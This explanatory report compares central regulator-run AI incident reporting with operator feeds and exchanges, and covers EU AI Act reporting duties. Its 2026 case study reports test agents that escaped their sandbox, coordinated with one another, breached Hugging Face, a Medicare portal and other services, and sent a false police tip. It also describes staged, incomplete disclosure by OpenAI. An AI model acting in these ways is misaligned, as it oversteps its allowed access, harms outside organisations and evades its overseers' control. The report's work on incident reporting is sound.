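# Sharing AI safety information: central reporting to regulators compared with feeds and exchanges run by operators

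## What is shared, and how the designs differ

AI safety information consists of reports of incidents, near misses and flaws in AI systems, and the warnings and fixes drawn from them. The organisations that build or run these systems ("operators") usually see a failure first. Other operators often use the same model, or a similar one behind similar safeguards, so the same failure can happen to them. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and computer security have long had organised ways of sharing safety information. In AI, such arrangements are recent and few, and people disagree about who should run them.

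In a centralized design, one body, usually a regulator or the keeper of a single database, receives the reports, interprets them and decides who hears about them. In a federated design, many independent bodies publish in a common format, and each decides what to send, accept and act on. An exchange falls between the two. It is a joint body, run by or for its members, that collects confidential reports and returns lessons to them.

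### Flaws, incidents, near misses and mitigations

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to read suppliers' websites and answer email. The agent follows instructions hidden in the pages it reads, which is a flaw whether or not anyone exploits it. If a page contains a hidden instruction to send out the customer list, and the agent emails the list to a stranger, that is an incident. At a second shop, the agent writes the same email, but the mailbox is full and the message never leaves. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Both shops then require a person's approval before the agent sends any file outside the company, which is a mitigation. All of this information would be useful to a third shop with the same agent.

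Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use slightly different categories. They count near misses as incidents, and they divide flaws into hazards (a dangerous capability or condition inside a system) and situations (the same hazard once the system is deployed). They separate flaws from incidents because different people often know about each. A customer or bystander may notice an incident from its effects, but someone has to look for a flaw, usually by attacking or testing the system.

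Laws and databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by volunteers and a small nonprofit, accepts "near harm" events. The European Union's AI Act and the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, require actual harm. California's law mostly requires harm but also covers one kind of dangerous deception by a model before any harm occurs.

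This matters because near misses are probably the larger part of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. Whether AI follows a similar pattern is unknown, partly because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

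### Why operators stay silent

Filing a report burdens the operator and mostly helps others. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, list four things that discourage developers from reporting. A report may reveal commercial secrets, damage the developer's reputation, or become evidence in a lawsuit, and the developer has no assurance that its rivals will take the same risks. They add that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may lead some developers to test less rigorously.

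Fear of liability is the barrier to sharing with the most evidence behind it. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if courts could not obtain them. The survey measured doctors' intentions rather than AI companies' behaviour, but the same pattern appears among firms. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, companies that suffer cyberattacks sometimes suppress their own investigators' findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. Competition law is another worry, because rivals who exchange information can look like a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests an exemption modelled on the 2015 US exemption for cybersecurity information.

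Kolt and colleagues propose several remedies:

- **Reciprocity:** only developers that contribute reports receive them.
- **Anonymised reports:** other developers see the event without the name, while government sees both.
- **Safe harbour:** a rule that limits punishment or liability for those who report in good faith.

Each has a weakness. Reciprocity stops free riding, but it also excludes small operators that run the same agent and have nothing to contribute. Anonymity offers little protection when only a handful of companies could have had the incident, and Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may infer the company's name from the details. A safe harbour requires legislation, and if its terms are too generous, it protects careless operators as well as honest ones.

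### Who stores, who decides, who compels

Arguments about centralized and federated designs tend to merge three questions: who stores the data, who decides what a report means and who should hear of it, and who can compel a report. Different bodies can fill these roles. American pilots, for instance, report in confidence to NASA, which stores and analyses the reports but has no power to punish anyone. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI governance arrangements, likewise uses separate criteria for whether an official channel exists, whether reporting is compulsory, whether near misses count and whether anyone passes the information on.

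The word "federated" adds to the confusion because it has at least three meanings. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses it for "a centralized framework prescribed by a singular authoritative government body". One authority sets minimum requirements, and agencies and other organisations adapt them. The paper gives American healthcare as a warning. More than half the states based compulsory reporting on a list of serious events from the National Quality Forum, a nonprofit, but states added, dropped or reworded items, so nobody can reliably add up the results.

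*A Federated Architecture for Sector-Led AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2026) proposes that each Indian sector regulator hold its own incident database: the Reserve Bank for finance, a telecommunications body for telecoms, and India's AI Safety Institute for incidents that fit nowhere else. All would use one compulsory national format, and the institute would combine the anonymised records to look for patterns across sectors. Agarwal and Nene argue against a single database because cars and social media dominate the existing general collections, while telecoms and energy hardly appear. This is a fair criticism of databases that depend on visible failures, but sector databases might also stay sparse without a duty to report, which Agarwal and Nene want for high-risk incidents. They acknowledge that their plan, which is still only a design, needs mature regulators with technical staff and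 could make coordination worse without them.

Here "federated" has the third meaning, in which independent operators publish to one another, with no authority above them except whatever keeps the format common. An operator usually publishes a governance feed, a machine-readable stream of incident notices, warnings and policy changes that others subscribe to. CSET uses "federated" in a different sense, so its evidence for a "federated" framework supports common rules set centrally and does not directly support operators' feeds.

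| Design | Who stores the reports | Who decides | Who can compel a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | One body | The same body | The state, where a law creates a duty |
| Federated, as used here | Each operator keeps its own | Each operator, for itself | Nobody, unless a law or contract adds a duty |
| Exchange | A shared body | Staff or members, under the members' rules | The members, by shutting out those who do not report |
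| "Federated" in Dixon and Frase | Agencies and other organisations | Each of them, within minimum rules from one authority | Government |
| "Federated" in Agarwal and Nene | Sector regulators, one database each | Each regulator in its sector; a central institute for the national picture | Sector regulators, under existing laws |

Few regulators can yet compel reporting. Wei and Heim (2026) found only four jurisdictions with reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. An exchange can apply softer pressure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests charging membership fees and requiring members who want the benefits to report their own incidents.

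### The choices inside a reporting system

Two centralized reporting systems can work in opposite ways. Wei and Heim studied nine American industries where failures can kill people or cause widespread damage, including nuclear power, dams, pesticides and rail, and derived seven dimensions for describing any reporting system.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable for them |
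| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens next | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

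Whether a system is meant for learning or accountability constrains most of its other design choices. A system for learning depends on many candid reports, so it treats the people who file them leniently. Accountability requires names and penalties, which discourage candour. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare, and they suggest building separate ones. The two goals can sometimes be reconciled, however. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents with AI agents, cites European aviation rules that combine a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the person reporting.

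Who receives the reports matters for the same reason. Companies usually file compulsory reports with a regulator, which can act on them. Agencies without regulatory power tend to run the systems meant for learning, and people who submit reports trust these agencies more. Another argument for keeping the regulator out of these systems is that it may prefer not to invite reports that would make its own supervision look bad.

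Wei and Heim also distinguish three terms that writers on AI use interchangeably. Reporting goes from one party to another, usually a higher authority, disclosure goes from one party to many, and sharing goes in both directions among many parties, none of which has authority over the others. A centralized design relies on reporting, followed by disclosure if the receiver chooses. A governance feed is disclosure by one operator, and it becomes sharing only when enough other operators publish their own.

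On enforcement, Dixon and Frase argue for a hybrid of mandatory reports from organisations that the law names, voluntary reports from organisations and individuals it doesn't cover, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Each channel is incomplete on its own, because a mandate captures only what its drafters thought to define, volunteers report little, and citizens see only what reaches the outside world.

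They report that New York's compulsory hospital system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the body that accredits hospitals received 176 from the same state. The gap is real, but the ratio of about 63 to 1 overstates it, because the voluntary system asked only for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and New York's list may well have been broader. Their stronger evidence of low voluntary participation is that only 103 providers had registered with the federal government's voluntary patient safety programme, in a country with 6,129 hospitals.

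Mandates also have gaps. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, so companies did not report thefts of such data even when the thief also took the encryption key. States that closed this gap had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. The case for several channels is therefore sound, but it barely addresses how quickly a report in any of them reaches another operator.

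### Four tests

**Coverage** is the share of relevant incidents that enter the system. (Wei and Heim use the same word for the range of people whom a system invites to report.) Coverage is hard to measure because nobody can count unreported incidents. According to one of the few estimates, about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

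**Learning time** runs from an event at one operator to a changed practice at the others. It has five stages, and different things slow each of them:

1. *Detection.* The operator notices that something went wrong. Automatic monitors miss a good deal: in a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.
2. *Decision to report.* Lawyers and managers weigh the costs described above.
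3. *Triage.* Someone judges how serious the event is and whom it concerns. AI has no standard classification for this, so two receivers may rank the same event differently.
4. *Distribution.* The warning travels to other operators.
5. *Adoption.* They change something. A warning that sits unread in an inbox has taught nobody.

A feed can speed up triage and distribution, but it does not help an operator that has not detected its own failure, and it does little for a subscriber without staff to act on the notice. The question of who knew what at each stage recurs in the agent incidents of 2026, including the breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

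**Resilience** is how much of the information still flows when one body fails, loses its funding or shuts down. **Capture** occurs when those whose conduct the information concerns, or another party with its own interest, control what people report, release or act on. For example, car makers under investigation by the American road safety regulator have denied that defects existed and answered requests in confusing language, and one of them later recalled vehicles for the same defects. Vague rules about what they had to hand over made this easier. In a federated design, each operator alone decides what its feed contains, so it does not need these tactics. A central body can be captured in a different way, because whoever controls it controls everything it releases.

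### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty operators run similar agents, and on any given day each has a 1% chance of the same failure. The failure happens to one of them, which reports it. Each of the other 19 remains at risk until it changes its practice. If all 19 learn after 34 days, the expected number of repeats is

19 × 34 × 0.01 = 6.46, or about 6.5.

Now suppose the first operator publishes a feed. Nine others subscribe and change their practice within 2 days, while the remaining ten still wait 34:

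(9 × 2 × 0.01) + (10 × 34 × 0.01) = 0.18 + 3.40 = 3.58, or about 3.6.

Almost all the remaining repeats occur at the ten operators without the feed. Each one that joins saves 0.32 of a repeat, whereas making the feed instantaneous for the nine who have it would save only 0.18 in total. Two days is also generous, since all five stages have to fit into it. If detection alone took ten days and the rest took two, the total would be about 4.5. (The sums count a second failure at the same operator as another repeat. If one failure is enough to teach an operator, 6.5 becomes about 5.5 and 3.6 becomes about 3.1.)

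The calculation so far assumes that the first operator always reports the failure. If operators report only a share *c* of such failures, and the others take 100 days to discover an unreported one themselves, each unreported failure leads to an expected 19 × 100 × 0.01 = 19 repeats. The expected number of repeats per failure is then *c* times the figure for a reported failure, plus (1 − *c*) times 19.

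| Expected repeats when operators report… | 100% | 90% | 60% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 learn in 34 days | 6.5 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 15.2 |
| 9 learn in 2 days, 10 in 34 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 9.7 | 14.4 |
| All 19 learn in 2 days | 0.4 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 13.4 |

At equal coverage, the faster system always prevents more repeats. But a slow system that captures 90% of failures results in far fewer repeats (7.7) than a fast one that reaches everybody but captures only 30% (13.4). The fast system would need about 61% coverage to match the slow one. Whether a compulsory central channel prevents more harm than a quick voluntary one therefore depends on coverage and speed, which few real systems publish.

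A hub reduces the number of links that operators need. If every pair of the same twenty operators sets up its own two-way link, they need 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 links. With a hub they need 20, and a twenty-first member adds one link instead of twenty. But a hub also makes the network less resilient, because its failure cuts all twenty operators off from one another, while the failure of one of the 190 direct links cuts off only two from each other. A common format makes sharing without a hub much easier, because an operator can publish one feed for any number of readers, but each reader still has to find 19 feeds and judge what every notice is worth. Without a common format, the work grows quickly. Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies have imposed at least 45 cybersecurity incident-reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another.

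## The agent incidents of 2026: who knew what, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Both companies later published dated accounts, so this is one of the few AI failures where outsiders can measure how long each stage of discovery took. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, published in August. Outside advisers checked its key findings, and Hugging Face published its own account of the events it could see. But most of what is known about events inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI alone.

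| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents passing messages to one another and reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff let the evaluation continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5–6 July | A second alert; OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and repairs it | OpenAI's responders; the software's vendor, about the flaw only |
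| 11–13 July | The models compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | Everyone, except for whose models were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | OpenAI does not yet suspect its own models |
| 19 July | A third alert; OpenAI stops the evaluation | OpenAI's responders, who see no link to Hugging Face |
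| 20 July | The two companies compare credentials | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | Everyone |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its own records and finds three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the organisations affected | Two of the three; Anthropic could not yet reach the third |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings | Everyone |

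### Early warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had signs of trouble about seven weeks before Hugging Face did. A team at OpenAI saw the agents' messages in May but did not start a company-wide response. On 27 June, on-call responders investigated an alert and correctly traced the activity to a running evaluation, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. They advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the internal service they were using, responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and four days later the models were inside Hugging Face's systems.

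Each time, people at OpenAI noticed something but either did not understand what it meant or did not report it to someone who would. OpenAI concedes that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents were communicating with one another or why this mattered. It also accepts, in hindsight, that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

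OpenAI did quickly disclose the software flaw that the agents had exploited. On 6 July, a day after the second alert, it told JFrog, which makes the software behind the internal service. Software companies have an established custom that whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and gives it time to write a fix. OpenAI's staff had no equivalent custom for reporting that models under test had begun to cooperate and to break out. Other AI developers needed this information most, because their own models might do the same.

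A better reporting channel probably would not have prevented the intrusion, at least in June. Responders who see no reason to stop a test are unlikely to warn other companies about it, whether through a regulator or a feed. Laws that require reports only of actual harm probably would not have covered what the responders knew, either. A rule that specifies in advance which events must be reported, regardless of how the staff on duty judge them, has a better chance of preventing such an intrusion.

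OpenAI is now writing such a rule for internal use. It will list behaviours that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around boundaries or unauthorised coordination between agents, and grade them by severity. It will also specify who may pause work and who coordinates notices to affected parties. This is a sensible response to what went wrong, but other developers would benefit only if OpenAI also told them when a listed event occurred.

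### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals. Its public notice of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described an autonomous agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company had reconstructed the sequence from more than 17,000 logged events and reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not know which model was behind the agents, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anybody can download.

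The notice was still useful. It advised users to replace their access tokens and recommended a precaution other defenders could take immediately, which was to have a downloadable AI model ready to run on their own machines. Hugging Face had to switch to such a model when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial ones, because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests. Below the notice, a reader asked whether there was a notification feed for future incidents.

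On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer would, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this inquiry to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, but OpenAI's later report gives 17 July. By then OpenAI's staff had the records of two earlier alerts about agents misbehaving in cybersecurity tests, as well as a public description of an attack by agents, but nobody seems to have connected the alerts with the attack.

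Two days later, a third alert came in at 12:03 UTC. Responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later, but still saw no connection with Hugging Face. The connection emerged on 20 July, almost by accident. Among the files that the agents had left on an outside account, responders found credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and that it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its investigation.

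Each company had half of the evidence. Hugging Face's notice did not include server or account names, so OpenAI could not have recognised itself in it. If Hugging Face had circulated those details on 16 July, OpenAI might have made the match up to four days sooner. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, where the activity had ended by 16 July, but it might have kept OpenAI's models from breaking further into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July.

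Publishing such details, however, can alert an attacker or wrongly implicate a company whose server someone else has misused. These risks favour sharing technical identifiers through a confidential channel, such as an exchange, and putting everything else in a public notice. On 20 July a direct message between two security teams served as that channel, but only because OpenAI had a reason to send it.

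### What OpenAI's disclosure set off

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part the next day, 21 July, describing its findings as preliminary and saying it was sharing them early to help defenders. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported the same but relied on that post, so Anthropic is the only source for this claim. Still, a company has little reason to credit its main competitor falsely.

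On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The earliest dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had known that the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

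This case suggests that warnings from others can help an operator that has missed its own failure. Anthropic already had the evidence, some of it for about three months, but lacked a reason to look. Randomly sampling records will probably miss events this rare, but an operator that knows what to look for can find them in a day or two.

The fault that Anthropic found was also different from OpenAI's. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out, while Anthropic's had used a connection that should not have been open. A warning about one failure therefore led to the discovery of another. But Anthropic searched only cybersecurity evaluations, the kind of test that the warning concerned, so it could not have found misbehaviour elsewhere.

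How long did this learning take? The answer depends heavily on which event starts the clock.

| Counting from | Days to OpenAI's disclosure (21 July) | Days until Anthropic stopped its tests (23 July) |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting by OpenAI staff, about 26 May | 56 | 58 |
| First security alert, 27 June | 24 | 26 |
| Second alert, 5 July | 16 | 18 |
| Models enter Hugging Face, 11 July | 10 | 12 |

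In every row, only two days pass between the disclosure and a changed practice at Anthropic. Anthropic got the warning from a company blog, whatever duties OpenAI had to report the breach under European or Californian law. The industry had not yet set up its own exchange, SAFE. For an event this prominent, faster distribution could have saved two days at most. More time could have been saved in the weeks when OpenAI had the signals and did not act on them. A feed might matter more for lesser events that do not make the news, and for smaller operators without staff to follow every competitor's announcements.

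Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Meta also said in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported incidents from its own tests involving both companies' models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that one of these involved Claude Mythos 5. A letter from Representative Casar's office to OpenAI describes two unsanctioned actions by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and a further incident that Irregular had identified.

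OpenAI's disclosure caused Anthropic's, but it is not clear that it caused any of these. They show the value of a tester that works with several developers, because it can see the same problem in competing models and does not depend on the developers to announce it. But it sees only its own tests, and in Anthropic's case Irregular had missed the problem too.

### What came out later, and on whose terms

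Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it disclosed promptly but incompletely, and outsiders learned the rest in stages. Its post of 21 July credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July. The post gave no indication of the two earlier alerts or the sighting in May.

A week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the intrusion. Fortune (2026) compared it with the seven-bullet update OpenAI released at the same time, and described the pressure on OpenAI to share more. In the update, OpenAI disclosed that the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and into "a few" more during other evaluations. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services directly.

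The Black Hat talk on 5 August added the events of May and the failure of the internal service in early July. The timeline Willison drew from the talk does not include the 27 June alert. The August report revealed that alert and that an internal team had seen the agents' behaviour in May. It also revealed that on 26 May, agents doing unrelated work had used exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

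OpenAI probably had honest reasons for much of this delay. It had many records to review, and it had labelled its first findings preliminary. Hugging Face contributed its own evidence, which limited how inaccurate OpenAI's account could be, but Hugging Face could only describe what happened on its own systems. For the period before 11 July, OpenAI decided what to release and when, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had not yet found a fact or had not yet chosen to publish it.

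At OpenAI's invitation, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at the company's offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that, apart from exceptions they point out, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The report is good evidence about the models' behaviour but weaker evidence about the company's response, because the review covered 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the sighting in May and the days in which OpenAI worked out what had happened and decided what to say.

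In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. In the letter, the office cites researchers who suggest that OpenAI knew of one such case, on a German website, by June, and cut off the agents' access. The office raises this allegation as a question, but if it is true, OpenAI had relevant information before the first security alert and did not share it.

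An operator that publishes its own failures also chooses how to classify them. Anthropic argues in its post that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access. That is a fair reading of part of the evidence, but in the four runs involving its oldest model, Claude recognised that the target was real and carried on. Readers can make this objection because Anthropic included that detail, which a feed carrying only the operator's conclusion would have omitted. Anthropic was also arranging for METR to review the incidents.

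Publishing details of an incident also carried legal risk. In the week that OpenAI published its technical report, Axios noted, Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena over the breach, and other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents. The breach was already public, so the report did not cause these inquiries. But any company deciding whether to publish an embarrassing internal alert will have seen that investigators would read it.

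### How long the affected parties waited

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, but in other cases that year, the people affected had to wait for the operator to tell them.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November 2026 article in Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, an October 2026 article in Fortune.

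| Incident | Event | Operator tells the affected party | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests (earliest incident) | April | 27 July at the earliest | At least 88 days |
| Medicare portal | June | September | 63 to 121 days |
| Philadelphia police | July | About two months later | About 60 days |

The Hugging Face intrusion was the case with the short interval, and the one in which the victim had its own evidence. That evidence may have shortened the interval, since OpenAI's responders learned what their models had done by comparing notes with a company that had already investigated. But four cases cannot establish a pattern, and this intrusion was also by far the noisiest of them.

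These intervals combine slow detection with slow decisions to report, which need different remedies. Anthropic took at least 85 days to find the earliest incident, then three days, including a weekend, to notify the organisations. A legal deadline for reporting known incidents would have saved almost no time there, but a duty to search test records regularly could have saved months. The Medicare interval would call for a different remedy if OpenAI knew about the breach for most of it.

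On 28 July, at least four weeks after the Medicare portal was breached, OpenAI stated that its review so far had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. The statement may have been accurate, since the breach had minor effects, but a public assurance like this could not have given the Australian government any reason to check for a breach.

Trajectory Labs and the research group Epoch AI took a different approach, publishing paired reports on an incident that concerned them both. Each knew that the other could publish. An organisation in that position has less to gain from leaving out an awkward fact, since the other may well include it, and more reason to publish promptly, before the other's version becomes the accepted one. Hugging Face could put similar pressure on OpenAI. The Australian government and the Philadelphia police could not apply such pressure, because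 they did not know about the incidents.

### Who may talk to an outside evaluator

An outside reviewer can substitute for a well-informed victim if people inside the company are free to talk to it. In early October, a dispute at OpenAI put that freedom in doubt. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for it.

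OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly broke its rules on handling information. OpenAI gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

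The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while it went on. They say Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time.

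The other two cases are less directly about METR. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, senior people at OpenAI supported this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account that she had been given access to for recruiting. She says that she had asked the IT department to remove her access, and that she reported a sensitive message within minutes of opening it by accident.

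The public evidence does not settle who is right. If OpenAI is right, it enforced a kind of confidentiality rule that outside review depends on, because a company will not open its records to an evaluator if it cannot control what else its staff pass on. If the researchers are right, the channel to METR ran on informal norms that the company could reinterpret afterwards, harming the employee who had relied on them. According to the letter, former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The signatories have an obvious stake in that claim, but the dismissals are unlikely to have made anyone at OpenAI more willing to talk to an evaluator.

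Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also ask it to keep a public commitment that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Written rules would help under either account of the dismissals, but they would still be the company's own rules. A safe harbour that protects only companies from liability would not protect the employee who passes on the information.

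## The European Union: serious incident reports to public authorities

Other developers learned of the Hugging Face breach from a blog post, but OpenAI also notified the European Union. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all 27 member states, imposes two duties to report serious incidents.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those so capable that their failures could affect the whole EU market or society. Their developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores loan applications. Their makers ("providers" in the Act) report to the market surveillance authority,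 a national product regulator, in each country where the incident occurred. The AI Office replaces the national regulator for some systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

Both duties centralize reporting. Article 73 resembles the Indian proposal by Agarwal and Nene, except that its databases are divided by country instead of by sector.

### What counts as serious, and how soon to report it

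The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Commission's draft guidance narrows one of them. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, only breaches that interfere significantly with fundamental rights on a large scale are reportable. One example is credit scoring that excludes people whose names come from certain regions. But the guidance covers only high-risk systems (European Commission, 2025), so developers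 of general-purpose models cannot rely on it.

Article 55 also sets no deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. The Code is a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

| Type of harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
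| Widespread breach of laws protecting individuals, across several countries | 2 days | No separate category |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

These are the maximum times allowed for a first report, which may be incomplete. Under Article 73, the time runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. Under the Code, it runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The Code also requires the developer to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and to file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

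The Commission has published a template for reports on general-purpose models and, according to act legal, has made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance is weaker than a safe harbour because it does not limit the fines or lawsuits that may follow from the facts in the report. For high-risk systems, the Act required guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission issued a draft, with a separate template, 55 days late (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

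### Which duties already apply

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The office can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. When OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems, a developer that failed to report would have broken the law, but the AI Office could not have fined it immediately.

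The status of Article 73 is less clear. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the need for changes partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

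However, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement concerns the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the online edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. Formally, the duty to report may already apply. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and until those take effect it is hard to see which systems the duty could cover. The practical start is probably December 2027. There is no record of Article 73's use, so any judgement of it has to rest on its text.

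### The path of one report

Suppose that the high-risk rules apply in full and a company sells hiring software across the EU. A customer in Spain discovers that the software has been rejecting thousands of qualified applicants because of their ethnic background. Following the steps in the European Commission's *Article 73*:

1. The customer tells the provider, which has at most 15 days from the discovery to report. It must report sooner if it establishes a likely link between its software and the harm.
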